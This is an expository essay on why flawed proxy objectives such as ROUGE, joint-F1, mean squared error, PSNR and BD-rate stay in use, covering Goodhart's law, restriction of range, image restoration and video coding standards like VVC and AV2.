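# Why flawed proxy objectives stay in use in engineering and machine learning

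## What a proxy objective is and how it stops tracking the goal

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimise, or base decisions on, in place of their actual goal. For example, a teacher wants her pupils to understand mathematics but cannot observe understanding directly, so she uses their exam marks as a proxy and works to raise them. The designer of an image compressor wants pictures that look right to a viewer, but usually minimises mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values.

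Machine learning often uses two proxies at once. For a program that summarises news articles, the goal is a short text that gives readers the important facts correctly, which nobody knows how to compute. Developers therefore train the program on a training loss, a number that the learning algorithm reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. For a summariser this is usually cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the next word of a human-written summary. To compare finished systems, developers use an evaluation metric, which may be different from the loss. The usual metric for summarisation has long been ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with a human one, much as BLEU does for translation. A model can lower its loss without improving its ROUGE score, and it can improve its ROUGE score without becoming more accurate.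 For example, writing that profits "fell" where the human summary has "rose" reverses the meaning but loses only one word of overlap.

Researchers knew about such defects early. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) calls ROUGE the most popular metric in its field and cites criticisms of it that go back to 2005. Ignorance can explain why researchers adopt a poor metric, but not why they keep it for another seventeen years after colleagues have published its defects. Similar histories recur across engineering and machine learning, which raises the question of why competent people keep optimising a quantity once they know that it does not track what they want.

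### Where a proxy acts

A proxy can affect how a system is trained, which system is chosen, and what is published or shipped. Summarisation metrics have been used in all of these ways. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists developers who use them to filter noisy examples out of training data, and others who use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score. Some systems write several candidate summaries and output the one that scores best. Researchers also use the metrics during development to decide which ideas to keep. Deutsch and colleagues point out that metrics are also used to rank rival groups' systems, and so to decide which one counts as the state of the art. A company that releases a new version only when it outscores the old one is likewise using the metric to decide what to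 ship.

These uses put very different amounts of pressure on the proxy. A training algorithm takes thousands of small steps, each chosen to lower the loss, and will use any easy way of lowering it. A developer who picks the best of ten finished systems exerts far less pressure. A leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by score) falls in between, because no single team pushes as hard as a training algorithm, but many teams push in the same direction for years.

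Human judgement would be the obvious substitute, and Dai and colleagues give an example of the effort it takes. Mingqi Gao and Xiaojun Wan, who were assessing dialogue summaries, first paid crowdworkers for 7,000 judgements, which were collected in one day. The 14 systems' average scores for consistency ranged from 3.21 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, a gap that Gao and Wan thought too small to be real. They then turned to three student annotators, who took about ten days to supply 4,200 judgements. A program can compute ROUGE for thousands of summaries at almost no cost and gets the same result every time.

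### Three ways of failing

Critics of a metric may mean that it never matched the goal well, that it matched until systems improved, or that optimising it broke the match. These faults have different remedies, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A proxy that never matched the goal can stay in use for a long time because its validation looked convincing. Researchers usually validate a metric with a meta-evaluation, a study that in most cases correlates the metric's scores with human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for machine-written text, found that later studies often report no correlation, or inconsistent ones, for metrics whose inventors had validated them on a particular task. Even a solid correlation may have an irrelevant cause. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents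 before they answer, illustrates this with a hypothetical metric that measures only how easy a question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human ratings, but it would be useless for comparing systems because it would give them all the same score.

Dai and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ori Ernst and co-workers (2023) deliberately damaged summaries by replacing every verb with its dictionary form or every personal name with another name from the article. Metrics that had correlated well with human ratings of fluency and consistency failed to detect the damage. A metric can correlate with fluency without measuring it, because summaries that are good in one respect tend to be good in others.

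Automatic metrics for summaries seem to have stopped tracking quality when large language models arrived. In 2022 Tanya Goyal and colleagues compared summaries by a version of GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions, with those of the best specialised summarisers. GPT-3 scored much lower on the metrics, yet people who saw the summaries side by side preferred GPT-3's. This happened without anyone gaming the metrics. A plausible explanation is that resemblance to a reference summary was a fair sign of quality while most systems were poor, but stopped being one when a system could write a good summary that differed from the reference.

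Optimisation breaks the match between a proxy and its goal when someone raises the score in ways that do not serve the goal, as when a teacher drills her pupils on past papers until they can pass without understanding the subject. Past a certain point, the score may keep rising while results on the goal get worse, which is called over-optimisation. A metric that never tracked the goal needs replacing, and one that tracked it only for older systems needs testing again on current ones. If optimisation caused the mismatch, a new metric may fail in the same way unless the pressure to optimise it changes.

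Goodhart's law concerns this last kind of failure, although people now apply the name to all of them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control. More generally, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The popular version of the law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is too strong as a general claim because many targets stay informative for years.

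Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, offer one of several theories of why this happens, and separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors, so an employer who hires the applicant with the top test result hires partly for ability and partly for a lucky morning.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in storms stronger than its makers designed it for.
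- Causal: acting on the measure changes the relationship, as when an operator builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure, like the residents of colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional effect by treating the score as the goal plus noise. They regard the effect as unavoidable because selecting for high scores on any inexact metric also selects for errors that raise the score. The same model explains how a metric can become a worse guide to the goal as the systems it measures improve, even if nobody games the metric and it doesn't change.

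### A metric that works across the field and fails at the top

Suppose that a metric's score equals a system's true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Noise here means anything in the score that has nothing to do with quality, such as a preference for a certain phrasing. Researchers validate the metric on a wide collection of systems, old and new, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 10. If quality and noise are independent, the correlation between score and quality is

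r = 10 / √(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96.

If both also follow normal distributions, the metric correctly orders a share of ½ + arcsin(r)/π of the pairs of systems, or about 91%. The researchers publish this excellent result.

Some years later, the weak systems are gone. The leading ones are all good, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The metric's noise still has a standard deviation of 3, so the correlation between the metric and true quality among these systems is 1/√(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32. The metric orders about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

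| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation with the metric | Pairs in the right order | Average true lead behind a measured lead of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 91% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.2 |

Statisticians call this restriction of range. The metric is the same in every row. The published figure of 0.96 is still correct, but it describes systems that nobody is choosing between any more. Repeating the validation with the new systems added to the old ones would barely change the figure, because most pairs would still compare a strong system with a weak one. So a metric can have a high published correlation and still fail on the systems people now choose between.

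Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE, an automatic metric for summaries, with human ratings. They used two datasets, SummEval with 16 summarisation systems and REALSumm with 25, in which people had judged 100 summaries per system. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike, 0 when they agree no more than chance, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE agreed with the human ranking at 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. But a survey of recent papers found that the average improvement claimed over earlier systems was only 0.5 ROUGE points. For pairs with scores that close, agreement fell to 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. Leaving ties aside, this means the system people rated higher also had the higher ROUGE score about 54% of the time on SummEval and 50% on REALSumm.

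These estimates are rough. Only about a fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs, some two dozen, lay within 0.5 points of each other, and the human rankings changed noticeably when a different sample of articles was drawn. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the human rankings. Not every metric collapsed. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representation of their words, fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of SummEval pairs, which is a large drop but still better than chance. Deutsch and colleagues also thought that a long run of ROUGE gains probably does lead to better summarisers, even though many of the individual gains are illusory.

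Search evaluation shows a similar drop with a much newer metric. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) examined results from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, in which a language model had replaced human assessors in judging the relevance of documents. The system rankings based on the model's judgements and on human judgements agreed at a tau of 0.89 over all systems, but only 0.51 among the top 20. The system ranked first by the automatic judgements came fifth in the human ranking, and the system the human assessors ranked first came sixth in the automatic ranking.

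Agreement does not always fall when the set of systems shrinks. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which proposes a metric for machine-written reports, recomputed its results on the 12 entries, out of 59, that competing teams had marked as their highest priority. Tau changed by 0.01, and some simpler variants of the metric did better than they had on all 59. This is a weaker test than it appears, because keeping each team's preferred entry removes near-duplicates but not necessarily weak systems, so the 12 may have differed in quality about as much as the 59.

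### The HotpotQA leaderboard

Restriction of range can occur even when no one is optimizing for the metric. It is harder to establish whether optimizing for it does further harm, because a study would have to track how well the metric matches the goal over time, and few have tried. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) attempts this with the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A system must answer each question and mark the sentences that support its answer, which serve as its explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how closely both the answer and the marked sentences overlap with those of human annotators.

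Schuff and colleagues obtained the predictions of ten systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial systems for comparison, for instance by pairing correct answers with random sentences. They recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States and assigned five to each system. Each worker judged 25 questions, saying whether the answer seemed correct and whether the explanation helped them decide, and then rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. The researchers sorted the real systems by submission date and computed Kendall's tau between joint-F1 and the human ratings in a sliding 12-month window. The correlations were moderately positive at first but then declined, and some were negative in the later windows. Changing public taste cannot explain the decline, because the workers rated all the systems in one experiment.

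Joint-F1 was a doubtful measure of explanations in every period. Most of the correlations between the leaderboard's scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. One artificial system got a perfect score because it returned the annotators' answers and sentences, but the workers rated its usability at 83 out of 100, lower than seven of the ten real systems.

The evidence for a decline over time is weak. The ten systems are dated between February 2019 and January 2022 on the HotpotQA leaderboard, with at most five in any 12-month window. Five systems make ten pairs, so reversing one pair moves tau by 0.2. The ratings were also noisy. Agreement between workers on whether an explanation helped was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A negative tau may therefore rest on very little data. For example, three systems dated between November 2020 and February 2021 had joint-F1 scores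 of 0.74, 0.72 and 0.66, while their average helpfulness ratings rose from 5.6 to 6.1 to 6.3 out of seven, but each average came from only five workers.

Schuff and colleagues attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, but their figures also allow restriction of range as an explanation. Among the three 2019 systems with a leaderboard rank, usability ran from 68 to 90, and joint-F1 put them in the same order as the workers did. Among the three from the winter of 2020–21, usability ran only from 87 to 88, and so narrow a range would have weakened the correlation whether or not anyone had been chasing the score. The newest of the ten systems had both the highest joint-F1 of the real systems and the highest usability rating, which fits badly with the idea that the competition had made systems worse for users. Telling the two explanations apart would take ratings of many more systems from each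 period, with an equally wide spread of quality in each group.

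## Mathematical convenience: squared error in signal processing

The faults of squared error are easier to demonstrate than those of a leaderboard score, because anyone can compare two pictures with the same error side by side. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, described MSE as the dominant measure of performance in signal processing for more than 50 years, despite wide criticism that it poorly predicts what people see and hear. Its reputation was especially bad in image processing, their own field, yet engineers there used it nearly as much as elsewhere. Most of the reasons Wang and Bovik gave for its continued use are mathematical. A range of design problems are easy to solve with squared error but hard with almost any other measure.

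### The formula and its decibel version

For an original signal x and a reconstruction y, each with N samples,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

In a greyscale image the samples are pixels. With eight bits per pixel, each value is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Image researchers usually restate the MSE as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE),

where L is the largest possible range, here 255. An MSE of 309 gives 65,025/309 ≈ 210, and so a PSNR of about 23.2 dB. An error of 17.6 grey levels at every pixel would produce that figure. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. For any one image, PSNR and MSE always rank reconstructions in the same order, so PSNR has the same strengths and faults.

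### What the formula saves an engineer

Wang and Bovik gave six reasons for the popularity of MSE, beginning with its simplicity. Computing it takes one multiplication and two additions per sample, or about six million operations for a greyscale high-definition frame. A program can process each pixel independently of its neighbours. MSE has no settings to choose, so two laboratories that compute it for the same files get the same number.

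The square root of the MSE is also a distance. It is proportional to the straight-line distance between two signals of N samples, each treated as a point with N coordinates. It is zero only when the signals are identical, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so an engineer can bound an error without measuring it. If compression introduces a root-mean-square error of 3 grey levels and a later change of format introduces another 4, the final image has a root-mean-square error of at most 7, whatever the pattern of the two errors. The mean absolute error is also a distance, so this property is not unique to squared error.

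Image compressors commonly apply a transform that turns pixel values into coefficients for coarse and fine patterns, and then round the coefficients to save bits. If the transform is orthogonal, it only rotates or reflects the coordinates, which leaves the total squared error unchanged. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have errors of 3 and 1, and the transform computes their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the errors become 2.83 and 1.41. The sum of their squares is still 10, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 4 to 4.24. An engineer who uses squared error can therefore decide how coarsely to round each coefficient and know exactly how much total error this will cause in the pixels, without converting the coefficients back.

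Squared error is also easy to minimise, because it is convex and differentiable. Plotted against the reconstructed values, it forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point. If the reconstruction depends linearly on the settings the engineer can adjust, setting the slope to zero gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. Absolute error has a kink at zero and generally can't be minimised this way. Even when squared error has no closed-form solution, its slope and curvature are easy to compute, which helps a program search for the minimum step by step.

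When errors are independent and average zero, their MSEs add, because the products of the errors also average to zero. If a camera contributes 20, compression 30 and transmission 10, the total is 60. The engineer can see that compression causes half of the error and work on that first. In practice this is an approximation, since compression errors depend on the picture.

The last of the six reasons is convention. Earlier papers report MSE or PSNR, so researchers can compare a new algorithm with older ones without rerunning old software. Wang and Bovik observed that this saves effort and spreads the use of MSE. Unlike the other five reasons, this one does not depend on the error being squared, and it would apply to any measure that had been adopted first.

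None of the six is a claim that squared error measures the harm an error does. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who developed the theory of least squares for astronomers and surveyors, acknowledged that his choice of the square was arbitrary. Pierre-Simon Laplace had measured the loss from an error by its absolute value, and Gauss wrote in 1823 that "this convention is no less arbitrary than mine", in an English translation quoted by the magazine Significance. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, reports that Gauss called the square the simplest function of its kind and alluded to other advantages without explaining them. Gauss could compute with the square, whereas Laplace's choice made the calculations practicable only for errors with a normal distribution.

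### The best estimate is an average

Much of signal processing consists of estimating an original from a damaged observation, such as a noisy, blurred or incomplete photograph. Wang (2011), in *Applications of Objective Image Quality Assessment Methods*, states the general problem as finding, from the observation Y, the estimate with the smallest expected distortion from the unknown original X. This is difficult for most measures of distortion, but for squared error the answer is always the conditional mean, the average of all the originals that could have produced the observation, weighted by their probability.

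The proof takes a few lines. Consider one pixel, write m for the conditional mean E[X | Y], and let a be any estimate. Since X − a = (X − m) + (m − a), squaring and averaging give

E[(X − a)² | Y] = E[(X − m)² | Y] + (m − a)².

The cross term, 2(m − a) E[X − m | Y], disappears because X − m has mean zero given Y. The first term on the right does not depend on the estimate a, and the second is zero only when a = m. So the best estimate is the conditional mean, and the remaining error is the variance of X given Y. The MSE of an image is an average over its pixels, so one can solve for each pixel separately, however strongly neighbouring pixels depend on one another.

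Computing a conditional mean may still require a full description of the probabilities, which engineers seldom have. The Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise and blur, avoids this by considering only linear estimates. Take a signal with mean zero and variance 100, and add independent noise with mean zero and variance 25. The filter multiplies each noisy reading by a gain g. It loses a share 1 − g of the signal and lets through a share g of the noise, so the expected squared error is

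100(1 − g)² + 25g².

The slope of this expression, −200(1 − g) + 50g, is zero at g = 0.8, where the error is 100 × 0.04 + 25 × 0.64 = 20. Leaving the readings unchanged (g = 1) gives an error of 25, and replacing them all with zero (g = 0) gives 100. The engineer needed only the two variances and a line of algebra to find the best g. If the signal and the noise are both normally distributed, 0.8 times the reading is also the conditional mean of the signal, so no more elaborate method can achieve a lower MSE.

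However, the filtered signal is flatter than the original. Its variance is 0.8² × 125 = 80, compared with 100 for the original. For an image, the Wiener filter has a separate gain for each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine texture, and fine texture usually has little variance. If the texture's variance is 5 and the noise variance is still 25, the gain falls to 5/30, or one sixth. The filter removes nearly all of the noise at that frequency, but it also cuts the texture to a sixth of its amplitude, which lowers the texture's variance from 5 to about 0.14. This is the best possible result by MSE, but a viewer may well call it blurred.

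### What the formula leaves out

Wang and Bovik tested, one at a time, four assumptions that engineers make when they judge pictures by MSE. The first is that the arrangement of the pixels does not matter. They added noise to a photograph, then sorted the pixels of the clean version by brightness and rearranged the noisy version in the same way. The MSE stayed the same, but the noise looked much worse in the sorted picture. The second assumption is that it does not matter how the error relates to the picture. An error pattern that closely followed the content of one photograph was fairly hard to see there, but the same pattern badly disfigured a different photograph, though the MSE was again the same.

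The third assumption is that the sign of an error doesn't matter. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel gives an MSE of 400, and so does adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting it from others at random. The first picture is brighter, while the second is covered in speckle. Finally, MSE gives every pixel the same weight, even though noise of uniform strength is obvious on a smooth surface such as a face and almost invisible among patterns and textures.

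Wang and Bovik also altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in eleven ways and computed the MSE of each version. The PSNR values below follow from their MSE values.

| Alteration | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 23.3 |
| Brightness shift | 309 | 23.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 23.2 |
| Impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) | 313 | 23.2 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 23.2 |
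| Blur | 308 | 23.2 |
| Small rotation, either way | 577 and 590 | 20.5 and 20.4 |
| Slight zoom out | 694 | 19.7 |
| Small sideways shift, either way | 871 and 873 | 18.7 |

The first six pictures have nearly the same MSE, between 306 and 313, but clearly differ in quality. Stretching the contrast or raising the brightness leaves the face intact, whereas heavy compression and blur destroy detail. The rotated, zoomed and shifted pictures look nearly as good as the original, although their MSE is roughly two to three times as high. Shifting a picture sideways moves every edge by a few pixels, which hardly bothers a viewer but produces a large squared difference along each edge.

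Wang and Bovik chose these distortions to make a point, but an automatic search led to the same conclusion. A program started from a noisy picture and altered it in small steps to raise or lower its structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares local patterns, while holding the MSE fixed. The resulting pictures differed strikingly in quality despite having identical MSE. Wang and Bovik had helped to invent SSIM and had an interest in its success, but readers can judge the printed pictures for themselves.

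MSE's sensitivity to small movements also causes errors in tasks that don't involve human perception. In another test, a program tried to recognise 2,430 shifted, scaled, rotated or blurred digits by matching each one to the closest of ten templates. It misread 40.4% of them when it measured closeness with MSE, compared with 2.3% when it used a variant of SSIM that tolerates small movements.

### Why squared error favours blur

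Minimising MSE tends to produce blurred pictures because the estimate that minimises it is the conditional mean. Suppose a pixel in a damaged photograph is equally likely to show a dark hair, with value 0, or the lighter background, with value 100. An estimate of 50 is off by 50 in either case, so its expected squared error is 2,500. An estimate of 0 or 100 is right half the time and off by 100 the other half, so its expected squared error is 5,000. The grey estimate therefore has half the expected squared error, a difference of about 3 dB, although the pixel is certainly not grey.

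Thousands of arrangements of strands may fit an observed image of a head of hair. Each arrangement is sharp, but their average is a smooth patch. An algorithm that picked one arrangement at random, according to its probability given the observation, would have exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. A realistic image of hair can therefore have a much higher MSE than a blurred one.

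More powerful algorithms have the same problem. A neural network trained on squared error learns to approximate the conditional mean, and a larger network with more data will usually approximate it better. The average itself becomes sharper only when the network is given additional information about the original, which narrows the range of possibilities.

Wang and Bovik gave an example of how the preference for averages can make a restored image look worse. They used two linear filters to restore a heavily blurred and noisy photograph with an MSE of 3,131. The filter that minimised squared error reduced the MSE to 1,064. The second, designed to maximise a statistical form of SSIM, reduced it to 1,116, about 0.2 dB worse, but they found its picture crisper, with better contrast and more detail. They based this on their own view of a single photograph, without testing independent viewers, but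 considered the difference typical of this kind of filter.

The second filter also complicates the explanation that MSE persists because it is convenient, since this filter took about as much work to compute as the first. For this problem, engineers could already optimise something closer to what viewers want, but such cases were rare. Wang wrote two years later that hardly any measure that predicts perceived quality well has any of MSE's convenient mathematical properties, and he gave this as the reason MSE still prevailed as a criterion for optimisation.

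Some researchers altered MSE to predict quality better while remaining easy to minimise. In *Perceptual Fidelity Aware Mean Squared Error*, Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) smoothed both images slightly before taking the squared difference, and reported that the result predicted perceived quality better than SSIM did. They suggested using it for compression and restoration. It could well help in compression, because it changes which errors an encoder should use bits to reduce. In restoration, however, the smoothed error is still a sum of squares, so by the same proof as before, the conditional mean still minimises its expected value. An algorithm free to choose any estimate would therefore return the same blurred average as it would under MSE, even if the new measure predicts quality better.

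### Where squared error is a sound choice

Sometimes squared error is the quantity an engineer wants to minimise. For a radio engineer trying to limit the energy of an interfering signal, the squared error is that energy. Squared error also suits many measurement problems. If the errors follow a normal distribution, minimising the sum of their squares gives the values under which the observations are most probable. The lecture notes *Relationship between Error, Loss Function and Maximum Likelihood* derive the corresponding result for absolute error, which fits errors with a Laplace distribution, where large deviations are more common. An engineer can therefore check whether squared error is appropriate by looking at the distribution of the errors.

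There is also a good argument for MSE when errors are small and resemble random noise, even if nobody knows the true cost. Suppose only that the cost is a smooth function of the pixel errors and is lowest when they are all zero. Near that minimum, the cost is approximately a weighted sum of the squares and products of the errors. If the errors at different pixels are independent, average zero and have the same variance, the products average to zero and each square averages to the variance, which is also the expected MSE. The expected cost is therefore approximately the expected MSE multiplied by a number that depends on the picture, so lowering the expected MSE for a given picture also lowers the expected cost.

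The argument fails when the errors form patterns, as they do in blurred or heavily compressed pictures. It also fails for comparisons between different pictures, because the same amount of noise is more visible on a clear sky than on gravel. An engineer can therefore use MSE with some confidence to choose between two amplifiers that add a faint hiss, but not to compare a blurred photograph with a grainy one.

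Fields such as medical imaging and remote sensing often put numerical accuracy before appearance, and an algorithm that invents plausible detail could mislead a doctor. This is a reason to prefer MSE to a measure of visual appeal, but MSE does not measure diagnostic value, which Wang listed among the things the field still needed to learn to assess. Erasing a faint lesion of 100 pixels, each 30 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, from a 512-by-512-pixel scan would raise the MSE by only 0.34.

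Wang and Bovik expected MSE to stay in wide use, and even hoped it would. But they wanted engineers to consider other measures where perception matters, and to compare new algorithms by several measures at once.

### PSNR and peer review

Seventeen years later, many of the newer image restoration systems are generative. They use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, and they can synthesise hair, fur or brickwork that the damaged photograph no longer shows. In *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of older and newer models on 100 images and found that PSNR tended to fall as realism improved. In their printed examples, the models designed for high PSNR achieve the best PSNR but badly over-smooth textures. They attribute the smoothing to regression towards an average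 over pixels, which is the same effect as in the two-value pixel, on a larger scale.

They also reviewed 26 restoration models published between 2014 and 2025. Twenty-five of the papers (96.2%) reported PSNR, while only five (19.2%) included a study with human viewers. Such studies have become more common since 2024, but PSNR remains in use. Mathematical convenience explains less of the continued use of squared error than it did in Gauss's time or even in 2009. A neural network does not need a training loss with a closed-form solution, and developers of generative models already train on other losses. Most of them still report PSNR, and of the six reasons, convention and how little computation it takes seem to explain that best.

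Yu and colleagues blame peer review for the continued use of PSNR. They write that most researchers still feel pressure to report better numbers on established benchmarks in order to publish, and they ask reviewers not to reject a generative method over a marginal drop in PSNR when its images are clearly more realistic. If reviewers do reject papers on such grounds, an author who knows that PSNR is a poor guide still has good reason to optimise it. However, the evidence that reviewers do this is thin. Yu and colleagues did not survey reviewers or examine rejected papers, and a table that includes PSNR does not show that anyone based a decision on it. They also remark that PSNR often serves more as a legacy reference than as decisive evidence.

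The figures do not show how much harm reporting PSNR does. It takes almost no effort and need not mislead a reader who also sees the pictures. Real-ESRGAN, the one model in the list whose paper left PSNR out, has about 34,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than five times as many as any other model listed. Stars reflect popularity with programmers and may depend heavily on ease of use, but they do show that the model attracted users without a PSNR score in its paper.

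Viewers do not always prefer the generative model. In a study that Yu and colleagues describe, viewers rated a diffusion model called SUPIR at least as good as HAT, an earlier model without diffusion, in 83.5% of comparisons overall. For hand-drawn pictures, however, they rated HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons, apparently because SUPIR distorted the drawn style. An algorithm can invent wrong detail, and a developer who stops measuring fidelity to the original altogether loses one way of noticing the error.

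## Procedures built around the proxy: video coding standards

Squared error is much harder to remove from video compression than PSNR is to leave out of a research paper, because both the software and the committees that write the standards depend on squared error. An encoder, the program that compresses a video, uses it to allocate bits among parts of the video. The committees compare proposed improvements by the bitrate they save at equal PSNR.

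### How an encoder spends its bits

An encoder divides each frame into blocks, which measure up to 128 by 128 pixels in Versatile Video Coding (VVC), the international standard of 2020. It can code each block in many ways. It may predict the content from neighbouring pixels or from another frame, split the block into smaller ones, and round the remaining error more or less coarsely. Each option leaves some distortion D, normally the sum of the squared errors in the block, and costs a number of bits R. The encoder chooses the option with the lowest value of

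J = D + λR,

where λ is the price of one bit, in units of distortion. Engineers call this rate-distortion optimisation. Suppose a block has two options:

| Option | Distortion D | Bits R | J when λ = 4 | J when λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 480 | 520 |
| B | 300 | 40 | 460 | 540 |

Option B removes 100 units of distortion for 20 extra bits, or 5 units per bit. The encoder therefore picks B when λ is 4 and A when λ is 6. Raising λ makes the file smaller but the damage to the picture more visible.

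This method works because the squared error of a frame is the sum of the squared errors of its blocks, so an encoder that minimises J in every block also minimises it for the frame. No other combination of options could then give less distortion without using more bits, because its total J would be below the minimum. With 500 blocks and ten options for each, the encoder tries 5,000 options instead of comparing 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. In practice, blocks affect one another because the encoder predicts later blocks from earlier ones, but encoders get good results while largely ignoring this.

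Many perceptual effects do not add up in this way. Suppose two neighbouring blocks of plain sky have a true value of 100, and the encoder can reproduce each as either 98 or 102. The squared error is 4 per pixel in every case. If both blocks come out at 98, the sky is very slightly dark, but if one is 98 and the other 102, a viewer may see an edge between them. A measure that registers the edge cannot score either block until the encoder has chosen a value for the other, and the other block's score also depends on its further neighbours. The encoder must then search combinations of values or settle for an approximation.

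The amount of computation is a further obstacle, because the encoder has to compute D for every option it tries. Hardware designers have to limit these trials even with squared error. *Meeting Report of the 43rd Meeting of the Joint Video Experts Team* (Ohm, 2026) describes a study by engineers at HiSilicon and Huawei on how to limit them for each block. The Joint Video Experts Team (JVET) developed VVC for the standards bodies ITU, ISO and IEC. A metric that needed a neural network, or a whole frame, for every trial would exhaust the available computation much sooner.

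### From two curves to one percentage

To compare two codecs (methods of compressing and decompressing video), engineers need a figure that covers a range of qualities. In 2001 Gisle Bjøntegaard proposed the one they still use, now called BD-rate. An engineer computes it as follows:

1. Compress the same video with both codecs at several settings, and record the bitrate and PSNR each time.
2. Plot the logarithm of the bitrate against PSNR and draw a smooth curve through each codec's points.
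3. Average the gap between the curves over the range of PSNR that both cover.
4. Convert this average from a logarithm back into a percentage.

If r(q) is the bitrate a codec needs to reach quality q, the average gap between q₀ and q₁ is

Δ = 1/(q₁ − q₀) ∫ [log₁₀ r_new(q) − log₁₀ r_old(q)] dq,

and the BD-rate is 10^Δ − 1. For example:

| PSNR (dB) | Old codec (kbit/s) | New codec (kbit/s) | Difference in log₁₀ |
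|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1,000 | 800 | −0.097 |
| 37 | 2,000 | 1,500 | −0.125 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 2,800 | −0.155 |

If straight lines join the points, the average gap is −0.125, and 10^−0.125 is about 0.749. The BD-rate is therefore −25.1%, meaning the new codec needs about a quarter less bitrate for the same PSNR. The logarithm keeps high bitrates from dominating the average.

This calculation does not require PSNR. An engineer could use another metric for the quality axis, or the average rating from a panel of viewers. BD-rate has the faults of whichever measure defines "the same quality".

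### Common test conditions and the AV2 results

A codec may reduce bitrate by 40% on recordings of computer screens and 25% on amateur video, so a BD-rate also depends on the choice of material. Standards groups therefore prescribe common test conditions, the fixed videos, settings and metrics they use to judge every proposal. *Video Quality Evaluation Methodology and Result of AV2 Compression Performance* (Lei, Vibhoothi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test conditions for AV2, the successor to the AV1 video format. The Alliance for Open Media, an industry group, develops both formats, and participants in the project wrote the paper.

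The AV2 conditions cover natural scenes, animation, games, screen recordings, amateur video and still images, all publicly available. Proposers compress each video at six settings of the quantisation parameter (QP), which controls how coarsely the encoder rounds. They must report several versions of PSNR, the structural measures SSIM and MS-SSIM, the colour-difference measure CIEDE2000, a measure of false bands in smooth areas, and VMAF, a learned metric that predicts viewers' ratings. The table shows AV2's bitrate savings over a research version of the AV1 encoder, averaged over the main test videos.

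| Configuration | PSNR-YUV | MS-SSIM | VMAF | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random access (streaming and storage) | 29.81% | 27.32% | 33.79% | 34.38% |
| Low delay (video calls) | 26.05% | 23.61% | 27.28% | 31.03% |
| All intra (every frame coded by itself) | 22.32% | 19.35% | 23.58% | 28.50% |
| Adaptive streaming (several resolutions) | 31.34% | 28.11% | 35.77% | 34.74% |

PSNR-YUV combines brightness with two colour components and gives brightness seven eighths of the weight. Every metric shows a large bitrate saving in every configuration, so the conclusion that AV2 compresses better does not depend on PSNR, although the size of the measured saving does. A streaming service that now sends 10 Mbit/s would need about 7.0 Mbit/s at equal PSNR-YUV and 6.6 Mbit/s at equal VMAF. Lei and colleagues report no viewing test that could settle which figure is more accurate, and they give no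 rule for when the metrics disagree about a proposed tool.

### What the test conditions switch off

A video standard specifies how a decoder turns bits into pictures. Manufacturers can design encoders as they like, as long as any compliant decoder can read the output. Engineers call the parts that the standard fixes "normative". The AV2 test conditions are meant to test normative tools, so they switch off several techniques used only by the encoder, including filtering the video before compression and content-adaptive QP, which rounds some parts of the picture more finely than others.

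Excluding these techniques makes sense because if one company's encoder distributed its bits more effectively than another's, the committee could mistake a better encoder for a better format. Manufacturers can still add the techniques to AV2 encoders later.

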